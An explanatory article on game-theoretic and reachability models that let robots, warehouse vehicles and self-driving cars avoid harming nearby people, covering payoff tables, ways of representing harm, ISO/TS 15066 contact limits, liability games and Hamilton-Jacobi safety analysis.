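# Game-theoretic models of machines that must avoid harming people nearby

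## The machine and the person as players in a game

Robot arms, mobile robots and self-driving cars work close to people, whose movements engineers cannot program. Engineers model these encounters with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. For example, a mobile robot carrying a pallet and a worker on foot may be approaching the crossing of two warehouse aisles, each about three seconds away. If both keep going, they collide. If one slows down, the other gets through and the one that slowed loses a little time.

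Engineers often design the machine to treat the worker as a moving obstacle, predicting the worker's path and keeping clear of it. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (Haug, Stippel and colleagues, 2026) describes the result in warehouses, where robots slow down, stop or make wide detours whenever a person enters their path, often needlessly, because the worker has already noticed the robot.

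A harder problem for prediction is that the worker's path depends on what the robot does. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2017) had seven volunteers walk across a gymnasium while a robot crossed at right angles, moving in a straight line at constant speed and never reacting to them. In 70 of 243 trials (29%), a walker who was on course to pass first gave way instead. In *How do walkers behave when crossing the way of a mobile robot*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2018) tested ten volunteers with the same type of robot, which now followed a rule copied from human walkers: pass behind a person who is ahead, and in front of a person who is behind. Walkers gave up their lead in 22 of 279 trials (8%). A forecast fitted to the first robot's trials would therefore have overestimated how often people gave way to the second.

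The samples are small, and the briefing changed along with the robot. Only the second group heard that the robot could adapt its path, which may explain part of the difference. But a person who walks differently because of a belief about the machine's rule is still reacting to the machine, and a model that treats the person as a moving obstacle cannot represent that reaction.

### The crossing as a table of payoffs

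*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) lists the standard ingredients of a game: players, actions, payoffs and information. Here the players are the person and the autonomous machine whose behaviour engineers are designing. An action is what a player does now, in this case "go" or "yield". A strategy is a rule that gives the player's next action for every situation the player may face, and the strategy set contains all the strategies the model allows.

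Actions and strategies are easy to confuse when a player makes only one decision. If the worker must decide without seeing the robot's move, the worker has two strategies, go and yield, which look the same as the actions. If the worker first sees whether the robot slows, there are four strategies: always go, always yield, copy the robot, or do the opposite. All of these are pure strategies, which involve no randomness. A player using a mixed strategy picks among pure strategies at random, with fixed probabilities.

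A payoff is the number a player gains or loses from an outcome. The payoffs below are rewards, so higher is better. Each cell lists the machine's payoff first. The values are illustrative.

| | Person goes | Person yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine goes** | −100, −100 | 1, −1 |
| **Machine yields** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

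A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If the person goes, the machine gets −100 by going and −1 by yielding, so it should yield. If the person yields, the machine gets 1 by going and 0 by yielding, so it should go. The person's payoffs mirror these. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The table has two in pure strategies, one where the machine goes and the person yields, and one where the person goes and the machine yields.

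A third equilibrium uses mixed strategies. Suppose the person goes with probability q. The machine's average payoff is then −100q + (1 − q), or 1 − 101q, if it goes and −q if it yields. These are equal when q = 0.01. By symmetry, the machine also goes with probability 0.01, so both go together once in ten thousand crossings on average. A warehouse with a thousand such crossings a day would see a collision about every ten days. Each player's average payoff is −0.01, a little worse than the 0 that both would get by always yielding. An equilibrium describes the players' incentives, and it can include any amount of harm that the payoffs make worth risking, though a heavier collision penalty makes going rarer.

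A cautious designer may instead prefer the maximin strategy, the one whose worst possible payoff is highest. The worst payoff is −100 for going and −1 for yielding, so the machine yields. Choosing at random between the two does not help, because any chance of going lowers the worst-case expected payoff below −1. The weakness of this rule is that if the person follows it too, both yield and neither gets across the warehouse. Their payoffs of 0 make this outcome look harmless only because the table leaves out what happens next, when both still have to cross.

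In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) analyse a street version in which a vehicle can maintain speed, decelerate or stop, while a family can wait or cross. The equilibrium with the highest payoff for the vehicle is "maintain, wait", but if the family crosses anyway, the payoffs fall to −50 for the vehicle and −100 for the family. The maximin choices are "stop, wait", so nobody moves. Most people would probably expect "decelerate, wait", which protects both sides with only a small delay, but neither Nash equilibrium nor maximin selects it. The paper therefore proposes an intermediate rule, under which each player prepares for the other to deviate from the equilibrium by up to an adjustable distance.

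Whether the players' interests conflict completely also matters. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a general-sum game, each player has a separate payoff, and their interests may partly agree. Three of the four cells in the crossing table add up to zero. The collision cell adds up to −200 because both players lose, so the worker and the robot share an interest in avoiding a collision. Engineers who want to model a worst-case human can remove this shared interest by giving the person the negative of the machine's payoffs, which makes a collision worth +100 to the person. That person goes whatever the machine does, and the machine's best response is to yield for −1, the same answer as maximin. The zero-sum assumption is used to plan for the worst case, not to describe what real workers want, and applying it over many time steps requires more than a table.

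So far both players have chosen at once. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. If the robot leads and the worker can see its choice, the worker yields if the robot goes and goes if the robot yields. The robot therefore gets 1 from going and −1 from yielding, so it goes. It keeps this advantage only while the worker sees the commitment and believes it. The survey *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes a model of this type by Johora and Müller, in which the pedestrian can continue, decelerate or deviate, and the car can continue or decelerate.

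### What the table leaves out

The two-by-two table leaves out distance and speed, and it offers no basis for choosing between its two pure equilibria. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 crossings in which one person controlled a simulated pedestrian and another a simulated vehicle, both changing speed in real time. Each player began with 50 points and lost some for every period of accelerating or braking. The first to pass gained 50 points. A collision erased both scores and carried a penalty of 100 points for the vehicle and 150 for the pedestrian. When there was no collision, the passing order varied with the starting positions and speeds, and the vehicle was more likely to pass first from an even start. Players were therefore using information missing from the table to settle on one equilibrium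 or the other.

Richer models put that information into a state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds that changes as the players act. A simple example is Sequential Chicken, which Soni and Fox (2026) tested in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who made 20 crossings each. The model divides both paths into squares. On every turn, both players choose at the same moment whether to move slow (one square) or fast (two squares), and they crash if both are within the last two squares. Payoffs are in seconds, so that crashing and waiting are measured in the same unit. Every state is a two-by-two game whose entries are the values of the possible next states. The computer solves the final states first and works backwards.

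Suppose both players are on square 3, near the end of the game. If both choose fast, they land on square 1 together and crash. If both choose slow, they land on square 2, and from there every combination of moves puts both inside the last two squares, because the model has no action for stopping. Only different speeds avoid the crash. When the penalty for crashing is large, each player's equilibrium strategy is therefore to choose each speed with nearly equal probability. Soni and Fox report that the probability of yielding on each turn rises towards one half as the players get closer. Players rarely get this close, since one of them has usually yielded earlier.

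The pedestrians' behaviour followed the predicted curve well until the last metre, where they almost always yielded. The best-fitting crash penalty was 3 seconds, compared with the 100 seconds built into the vehicle's controller. Firmware held the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, pedestrians had to take small steps from tile to tile, and a safety passenger could cut the power at any time, so the 3-second figure does not measure how much people want to avoid being hit by a car. The fitted penalty also does not distinguish near misses from contact.

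Simultaneous choice is an assumption, and some models use turns instead. In a turn-based game, only one player can move in each state. *Admissibility Over Winning* (2024) uses this form for a robot that has to finish a task while a person intervenes, with strategies that specify an action at each state. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a jaywalker's decision as a tree of moves with payoffs in seconds. The pedestrian's payoff is the car's arrival time minus the time needed to cross, about 2.67 seconds. A car four seconds away gives a payoff of 1.33, and a car two seconds away gives −0.67. Turns suit a shared workbench, where people and robot arms often alternate. At an aisle crossing, both players move continuously, so the modeller has to decide who "moves first".

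Models also differ in how much memory the players have. The controller that Soni and Fox built uses only the current state. If the worker is three metres from the crossing and moving at one metre per second, a machine without memory responds the same way whether the worker has just slowed down or just sped up. A machine that uses the history could go in the first case and yield in the second, but its strategy set would be far larger. Memory can also extend over many encounters. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, model people who adjust how often they act conservatively after many encounters with machines.

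Game models also differ in what a player can see while acting. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two standard cases, where xₜ is the state at step t and uₜ is a player's action. A fixed, or open-loop, plan depends only on the starting state, so uₜ = γₜ(x₁). A feedback strategy depends on the current state, so uₜ = πₜ(xₜ). If a robot's fixed plan is to move forward for the first three steps, it does so even if a worker stumbles into the aisle, whereas a feedback strategy includes an action for that state. The paper also covers one-sided observation, which fits a robot that sees a worker whose back is turned.

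The choice between feedback strategies and fixed plans affects the solution as well as its robustness. Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *More Information is Not Always Better*, point out that feedback strategies can express delayed commitment, such as waiting to observe the worker's speed before deciding, which fixed plans cannot. The two kinds of strategy often lead to very different equilibrium paths in general-sum games, but much closer ones in zero-sum games. For a broad class of zero-sum games, Gupta and colleagues prove that the path of a local feedback equilibrium (one that withstands small changes of action) also meets the necessary conditions for a local fixed-plan equilibrium, and that under an additional condition it is such an equilibrium. This result is useful because fixed plans are usually much easier to compute. But it covers only the path that both players follow in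 equilibrium, and a fixed plan does not adjust if the worker leaves that path.

People seem to notice the difference, but they don't always prefer robots that react more. In the hallway experiment in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), some participants found robots with a fixed strategy rigid or unresponsive even when there was no collision, and robots that kept adjusting to the person did better. However, *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* (Yamauchi, Tamura and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Neggers and colleagues in which people felt more comfortable crossing paths with robots that held a straight line or stopped than with robots that changed direction. The two results are compatible, since a robot that stops for people is using feedback and is still easy to predict.

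Finally, the machine may not know which kind of person it has met. Game theorists handle this with an extra player called nature, which randomly picks a player's type before play begins. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) models a cyclist and a vehicle meeting at a junction, where nature decides whether the vehicle is autonomous or human-driven. At the aisle crossing, suppose that an attentive worker yields and a distracted one walks straight on. By the arithmetic above, going is better than yielding only if the chance that the worker is distracted is below 1%. Haug and colleagues compute an awareness score between 0 and 1 from the direction of the worker's head, which is relevant evidence. However, the score measures how near the robot is to the centre of the worker's gaze and is not a probability. They have so far tested it only on a simulated worker.

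### The four choices that fix a model

A safety claim from any model of this kind depends on four choices: the payoffs, the person's strategy set, the machine's strategy set and the solution rule. The payoffs assign values to outcomes such as a collision or a delay, and the person's may be separate from the machine's or simply their negatives. A guarantee covers only the behaviour in the person's strategy set, so if the modelled worker never runs, a running worker is outside the guarantee. The machine's strategy set matters just as much. Two players on square 3 of Sequential Chicken face a coin toss because the model gives neither of them a way to stop. The solution rule can change the machine's behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. In the small crossing table, the machine goes in one pure equilibrium, yields in the other, goes once in a hundred crossings in the mixed equilibrium,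 and never goes under maximin.

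## How harm enters the payoffs

The crossing table assigns −100 to every collision, whether it causes a light bump or a broken leg. Because the machine earns 1 for getting through first, this number also sets how much a collision counts relative to delay. Designers can represent harm in other ways, and the choice changes what the machine does. Payoffs in this section are again rewards, except in the liability game, where the players minimise costs.

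### Four ways to represent harm

Suppose the robot can save two seconds by going first, with a one-in-a-million risk of injuring the worker, while waiting carries no risk. A designer who measures injury and delay on the same scale has to decide how much delay is as bad as one injury, say one million seconds. The risk is then equivalent to one second of delay on average, which is less than the two seconds saved, so the robot goes first.

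A designer can instead cap the probability of injury, for instance at one in 100,000 per crossing, and let the robot take the fastest action below the cap. In that case the robot goes again. A designer can also specify a failure set, which contains the states the machine must never enter, such as moving contact with a person. The robot then waits if any behaviour in the person's strategy set could lead to contact, however small the risk. Under a strict priority of safety over the task (a lexicographic order), the robot picks the fastest of the lowest-risk actions, which here also means waiting.

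Other numbers separate the four rules. The table keeps the same exchange rate and the same cap throughout.

| Situation | Cost | Cap | Failure set | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going saves 2 s, risk 1 in a million | Go | Go | Wait | Wait |
| Going saves 0.01 s, risk 1 in a million | Wait | Go | Wait | Wait |
| Going saves an hour, risk 1 in 1,000 | Go | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Going saves 0.01 s, risk 1 in 1,000, all of it from workers who run, and the person's strategy set has no running | Wait | Wait | Go | Wait |
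| Robot blocks an aisle. Staying risks 30 in a million. Moving away risks 20 in a million and costs 60 s | Stay | No permitted action | No permitted action | Move |

With a cost, a large enough gain can buy any risk. An hour is worth 3,600 seconds, and a one-in-a-thousand risk costs only 1,000.

A cap on the risk of injury allows any risk below it, even for a trivial gain, and it means little until the designer specifies what period it covers. In a warehouse with a thousand crossings a day, a robot that always used its full allowance of one in 100,000 per crossing would injure between three and four people a year.

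The robot goes in the fourth row because the failure set covers only behaviour in the person's strategy set. The other three rules do better there only because their risk estimate includes runners. If the designer had left runners out of that estimate too, all four robots would go.

Strict priority still gives an answer when every action is risky, but it ignores the task unless the risks are equal. A one-in-a-trillion difference in risk outweighs an hour of work. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that a robot could trivially satisfy the safety standards by staying switched off, and strict priority often leads to that result. With a short list of actions, a designer can get the same choices by setting a very large penalty for injury. But if risk grows with the square of speed, no finite penalty is large enough, because near standstill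 a little more speed saves time and adds almost no risk.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these approaches in a game between two four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's touchdown line on a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Some robots learned with a penalty for violations, and others with a limit on the expected number of violations, which is similar to the cap. The paper's proposed method uses a safety filter to keep the robot out of a failure set. The filter replaces the robot's planned action when that action would make failure unavoidable.

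| Method | Games won | Games without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 52.8% | 75.9% |
| Budget on expected violations (two versions) | 37.6% and 37.2% | 65.3% and 69.1% |
| Failure set with safety filter | 76.5% | 90.0% |

Most of the safety comes from the filter. When Wu and colleagues added it to the penalty-trained robots after training, the share of games without a violation rose to 89.2%, while the robots' win rate barely changed. About one game in ten still ended in a violation because the filter is a learned approximation. In ten attacking trials against a human opponent, the robot with the filter avoided violations in eight, compared with three for the penalty-trained robot without it.

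Wu and colleagues also point out that the probability of a violation depends on what the other player does, so a robot that kept within its budget against its training opponents may exceed it against a new one. This weakness matters in any game that includes a person. Penalties have the same weakness, because the designer has to multiply a penalty by a probability that also depends on the other player.

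### When a heavier penalty makes the other player careful

Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot decides that −100 is too mild and changes the robot's collision payoff to −1000. The person's payoffs stay the same.

| | Person goes | Person yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine goes** | −1000, −100 | 1, −1 |
| **Machine yields** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The two pure equilibria are still those in which one player goes and the other yields. In the mixed equilibrium, each player must be indifferent between going and yielding, because a player who did better with one would always choose it. Let q be the probability that the person goes. The machine's average payoff is −1000q + (1 − q), or 1 − 1001q, if it goes and −q if it yields. These are equal when q = 0.001. The person's payoffs have not changed, so they are still indifferent when the machine goes with probability 0.01.

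In this game, each player's equilibrium probability of going is 1 divided by the size of the other player's collision penalty. Raising the machine's penalty from 100 to 1,000 therefore leaves the machine going as often as before, while the person goes once in a thousand crossings instead of once in a hundred. Collisions become ten times rarer, at one in 100,000 crossings, but only because the person is more cautious. The machine's average payoff improves from −0.01 to −0.001, while the person's stays at −0.01. To make the machine go less often in equilibrium, the designer would have to make collisions worse for the person.

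A designer does not have to accept this result. The equilibrium calculation sets the machine's probability at the level that keeps the person indifferent, but the designer controls the software and can fix the machine's strategy, for example by making it always yield, as under maximin.

Another option is to estimate how often people go, then choose the machine's best response to that estimate. Suppose workers go in 0.5% of crossings. With a penalty of 100, the machine should go because 0.5% is below its threshold of 1%. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.1%, so the machine should yield, as the designer intended.

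The equilibrium is also hard to trust in practice. People would become more careful only if they knew about the new penalty, and a worker at an aisle crossing cannot see a penalty set in the robot's software.

### From a collision to an injury

A modeller can replace the single collision payoff with the chance of contact multiplied by the chance that contact causes an injury. An injury-risk curve gives the chance of injury as a function of impact speed v. The curve is often the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−(a + bv)), which researchers fit to recorded impacts separately for each severity of injury.

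With the illustrative values a = −8 and b = 2 (v in metres per second), the chance of injury is about 0.25% at 1 metre per second, 1.8% at 2 and 50% at 4. A machine that slows from 2 metres per second to 1 therefore cuts the expected harm about sevenfold, even if a collision is just as likely. The crossing table cannot represent this benefit because it has only one kind of collision.

Industrial robot arms are subject to a different kind of measure, a limit on the force and pressure of each contact. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published these limits in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace how the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2 incorporated them. Its Annex M, which is guidance, lists limits for 29 body regions. A new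 clause in the main text, 6.3.3, requires companies that install robots to measure contact forces and pressures. The British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), is identical to the ISO text and has a separate clause on assessing the risk of contact between moving parts and operators.

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* summarises the pain-based limits in ISO/TS 15066, under which unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain and even slight injuries are unacceptable. According to Zanella and colleagues, the numbers come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 100 healthy adults until they began to feel pain. That study covered only slow, sustained pressure. For impacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much, except on the skull and face. *Evaluation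 of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* supports the doubling, reporting that people typically tolerate about twice as much force in an impact as in pinching or clamping before it hurts.

A robot's controller needs a speed limit, and Zanella and colleagues show how to derive one from a force limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with the person's tissue as a spring of stiffness k between them. At the moment of greatest compression both masses move at the same speed. By then, conservation of momentum implies that the spring has taken up energy equal to ½ · m_R·m_H/(m_R + m_H) · v². A spring pressed with the maximum permitted force F holds F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted impact speed:

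v = (F/√k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

ISO/TS 15066 calculates the robot's mass as the payload plus half the mass of its moving parts. A robot arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load counts as 10 kilograms, and a person's forearm counts as 2 kilograms. With an illustrative force limit of 200 newtons and a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, the robot arm may move at 0.77 metres per second. If the forearm is trapped against a table and cannot recoil, the term 1/m_H disappears and the limit falls to 0.32 metres per second, before any reduction for sustained contact. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066 does not treat the trapped case separately in this formula. They also cite experiments in which the half-the-mass rule was usually too cautious but, in some arm positions, failed to account for effects that could hurt someone.

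In terms of the four representations, these limits define a failure set that starts at painful contact rather than at any contact. A robot may brush against a worker a hundred times a day without ever exceeding them. It is still uncertain where the boundary should lie. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports third-quartile pain-onset values below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, so about three-quarters or more of the participants would already have been in pain at the permitted load. The loads that caused the maximum pain participants could bear were above the limits, and very few of those who reached that point had even minor bruises.

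The limits also apply only to some machines. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 1 of the 2025 standard excludes service robots that deal with the public and applications involving mobile platforms, so a designer cannot simply apply the limits to a mobile warehouse robot.

### Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

A payoff based only on outcomes treats two equally severe injuries alike, whatever caused them. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example in which such a payoff overlooks harm. Without treatment, half of the patients with a certain disease die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, so a payoff that only penalizes deaths ranks them equally. But treatment 1 causes no deaths,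 whereas half of the people killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

Richens and colleagues define harm by comparing the actual outcome with the outcome of a default action, which here is giving no treatment. If U is the person's utility, the harm h is the average of max(0, U under the default − actual U). Only losses count, so a benefit to one patient does not cancel a harm to another. The decision-maker then maximises U − λh, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. A car faces a similar choice between braking and swerving if swerving could hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have missed.

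The definition depends heavily on which action is the default. A machine that takes the default action causes no harm by definition, so if a manufacturer made emergency braking the default, no injury from emergency braking would count as harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) raise the same objection using the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. They use a default level of utility instead of a default action. Under their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome whose utility is below this level and lower than that of the outcome in a relevant alternative.

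In the main example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. It would crash in eight seconds, but the system allows its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. They assign a utility of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to hitting the stationary car. If harm counts only as lost utility, the fence is the better choice and there is nothing more to settle. Under the causal definition, the car still harmed Bob if the default is that he is unhurt. The test holds fixed the fact that he never hit the stationary car, and given that fact, he would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence.

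However, the car did not *strictly* harm him, because doing nothing would actually have been worse. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes alerting him as a third action, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Whether the car strictly harmed Bob therefore depends on which actions the modeller included in its strategy set.

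These definitions add a distinction that matters to people, but they require more information than a plain penalty does. Richens and colleagues stress that a causal model is necessary because outcome statistics alone are not enough to determine what would have happened otherwise. At a crossing, that model has to include what the worker would have done if the robot had acted differently, which is the part of the encounter engineers know least about.

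### Whose harm counts and who is to blame

So far the machine has had only one person to protect, but a self-driving car also carries a passenger, whose risk its designer has to weigh against everyone else's. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked people online to program a car that meets five pedestrians in a tunnel. The car could swerve into the wall, which put the driver at risk, or continue towards the pedestrians. Earlier studies had mostly made death certain, but these four experiments varied the chance of serious injury.

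In the first experiment, 94 participants chose whether to swerve at risks of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, always equal for the driver and the pedestrians. They became less willing to swerve as the risk rose. A payoff that simply subtracts each side's weighted risk cannot reproduce this, whatever weight it gives the driver, because raising both risks in proportion doesn't change how they compare.

In the second experiment, 276 participants faced nine combinations of separate risks to the driver and the pedestrians. They swerved more often when the driver's risk was low or the pedestrians' risk was high. In the third, 111 participants said how high the pedestrians' risk had to be before the car should swerve. If everyone counted equally, this threshold would be one-fifth of the driver's risk, since there are five pedestrians. The average threshold rose with the driver's risk but always stayed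 below it, which corresponds to giving the driver less than five times the weight of one pedestrian.

De Melo and colleagues also treat the owners of such cars as players in a game with one another. In their illustrative payoffs, four owners get 16 points each if they all choose to have their cars hit the wall and 8 each if they all choose to hit the pedestrians. If only one owner chooses the wall, that owner gets 4 and the other three get 12. Each owner therefore does better by protecting the driver, although all four would prefer that everyone chose the wall.

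The fourth experiment tested whether people behave this way, with 200 participants and the driver's risk fixed at 90%. One group was told that 55% to 85% of earlier participants had chosen the wall, depending on the pedestrians' risk, and the other group was told 5% to 35%. The first group chose the wall more often, but many in the second group chose it too. Nobody was in danger, and a computer script simulated the other owners, so these results are better evidence of what people approve of than of which car they would buy.

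Courts and legislators influence the payoffs as well, by deciding who pays after a crash. Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, model this as a leader-follower game with three levels. A lawmaker sets standards of care, a manufacturer then chooses how good its cars' sensors are, and human drivers finally choose how carefully to drive. Each player minimises a cost made up of precautions and crash losses. If c_A and c_H are the care taken by the autonomous car and the driver, and σ_A and σ_H are the standards set for them, the manufacturer's share of the loss is:

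(σ_A/c_A) / (σ_A/c_A + σ_H/c_H)

Suppose the car takes twice as much care as the driver. The manufacturer pays one-third of the loss if their standards are equal, one-eleventh if the driver's standard is five times the car's, and five-sevenths if the driver's standard is one-fifth of the car's.

In the simulations by Di and colleagues, the manufacturer improves its sensors as autonomous cars become more common, up to about 70% of traffic. Human drivers respond by taking less care around these cars, which economists call moral hazard, but total crashes still fall. Caution moves in the opposite direction from the mixed equilibrium of the crossing game because the manufacturer commits first and drivers can rely on its cars to be cautious.

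The liability rule changes who is careful. When the driver's standard is one-fifth of the car's, the cars are very careful and drivers are careless around them. When it is five times the car's, drivers take more care. The driver-to-car ratio that minimises total social cost falls as autonomous cars spread, and drops below one once they make up more than half of traffic. While they are a minority, this ratio leads to slightly more crashes than equal standards do, because the lawmaker also counts the cost of precautions. Di and colleagues chose parameters that give the game a single equilibrium, and they assume one manufacturer and drivers who always recognise an autonomous car. The directions of these effects are therefore more informative than the percentages.

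Wu and colleagues use a much simpler rule in their touchdown game. When two robots collide, the one moving faster towards the other takes all the blame and loses. This keeps the game zero-sum, since otherwise both players would lose, and a computer can apply the rule using only the two velocities. But the rule doesn't account for who gets hurt. If a pallet robot moving at 1.3 metres per second meets a worker walking towards it at 1.4, the worker is at fault and the collision counts as a win for the robot. A machine trained on that payoff alone could gain by luring people into running at it. The safety filter works against this because it is based on the distance between the players, not on fault.

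## Planning against the worst the person could do

A robot can be outside its failure set and still be unable to avoid entering it. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second towards a worker who is standing still half a metre away. The robot hasn't hit the worker yet, but it needs slightly more than half a metre to stop. To stay out of the failure set, it has to recognise such states before it enters them, and which states those are depends on what the worker might do.

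The most cautious approach models the worker as an adversary who tries to cause a collision. This is the zero-sum version of the crossing game, played continuously instead of once. If the machine can avoid a collision with the adversary, it can avoid one with any real person who does only what the adversary could do.

### From pursuit to avoidance

The mathematics for this kind of planning began with problems of pursuit. In the early 1950s Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied what are now called differential games, in which two players steer continuously. In his best-known example, the homicidal chauffeur, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian on an infinite open plane. The car is faster than the pedestrian but has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly.

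Let s be the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, and let the driver win by coming within a distance L. Isaacs found that the driver can catch the pedestrian from any starting position if

L/R > √(1 − s²) + s · arcsin(s) − 1

For a car at 5 metres per second with a turning radius of 6 metres, and a pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second, the speed ratio s is 0.3 and the right-hand side is about 0.045. The driver therefore always wins if L is more than about 0.27 metres, which is less than half the width of a car. If L is smaller, a pedestrian who starts in a good position can dodge forever.

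Engineers who design safe machines reverse the roles, so that the machine evades and the person pursues.

### The smallest distance ever reached

In the avoidance game, the state x consists of the person's position and heading relative to the machine and the speed of each. Absolute positions do not matter on an open floor, and omitting them leaves fewer variables. A signed-distance function ℓ(x) gives the gap between the two bodies. It is positive when they are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap, so the failure set contains every state where ℓ(x) ≤ 0.

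The payoff is the smallest value that ℓ reaches during the encounter. The machine tries to maximize it, while the adversary tries to minimize it. If the payoff were the average distance instead, the machine could make up for a collision by staying far from the person afterwards.

The value function V gives the payoff that results when both players do as well as they can from a given state. A computer can find it by working backwards from the end, as in Sequential Chicken. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write the rule for one time step as

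V(x, k) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_d V(x′, k + 1) }

Here k is the time step, u is the machine's action, d is the adversary's action, and x′ is the next state. At the last step, V equals ℓ(x). In words, the smallest distance from now on is the lesser of the present distance and the smallest distance still to come.

As the time steps shrink towards zero, this rule turns into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. For the task of avoiding a failure set, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give a form equivalent to

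min{ ℓ(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0

The function f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V contains the slope of V along each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the players move. The equation implies that V is never larger than the present distance and that, wherever V is smaller, it stays constant as long as both players choose their best actions. Engineers call the whole method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

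The order of "max" and "min" determines which player sees the other's move. The machine's action comes first, so the adversary sees what the machine is doing at that instant and responds without delay. Hirsch and colleagues specify that the adversary's action may depend on the machine's past and present actions, but not on its future ones. No real worker reacts that fast, so the assumption is cautious. In many vehicle models the order makes no difference in continuous time, because the effects of the two players' actions on the state add up.

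The states where V is zero or negative form the backward reachable set. From any of them, the adversary can force a collision whatever the machine does. From any other state, the machine has a strategy that prevents a collision throughout the period the calculation covers.

A simpler method works forwards. It finds every place the person could reach in the next few seconds and keeps the machine's planned path out of that area. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2019) points out that this ignores the machine's ability to react later. For example, if a worker can walk at up to 1.6 metres per second, a robot planning to drive towards them at 1.5 metres per second for three seconds would need a gap of 9.3 metres. It would need far less if the method took into account that the robot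 can brake when the worker approaches.

### A robot and a worker on a straight line

Suppose a robot is driving along an aisle at 1.5 metres per second while a worker walks towards it at 1.6. The robot brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds, and it cannot steer around the worker. It travels 0.15 metres during the delay and 0.375 metres while braking, or 0.525 metres in total. This takes 0.6 seconds, in which the worker covers 0.96 metres. The smallest safe gap is therefore 1.485 metres.

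For a gap g, robot speed v, delay δ, braking rate b and a worker whose top speed is w, the value function is

V = g − (vδ + v²/2b) − w(δ + v/b)

With a gap of 2 metres, V is 0.515 metres, so the robot stops with that much room left even if the worker keeps coming. With a gap of 1.2 metres, V is −0.285 metres, and the worker can reach the robot while it is still moving at about 0.47 metres per second. Slowing down in advance reduces the safe gap to 0.96 metres at a robot speed of 1 metre per second and to 0.52 metres at 0.5 metres per second.

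Almost the same calculation applies to industrial robot arms. The ISO/TS 15066 rule for speed and separation monitoring requires a robot to stop before a person can reach it. The required distance starts with three terms: how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot moves while it reacts, and how far it moves while it brakes. If nobody measures the person's speed, the rule sets it at 1.6 metres per second. For the robot above, the three terms again add up to 1.485 metres.

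The rule then adds allowances for how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensors detect it, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If these allowances totalled 0.3 metres, the robot would have to keep 1.785 metres away. The industrial rule is in effect the solution of a game in which the machine can avoid the person only by braking. The value function extends the rule to machines that can also swerve.

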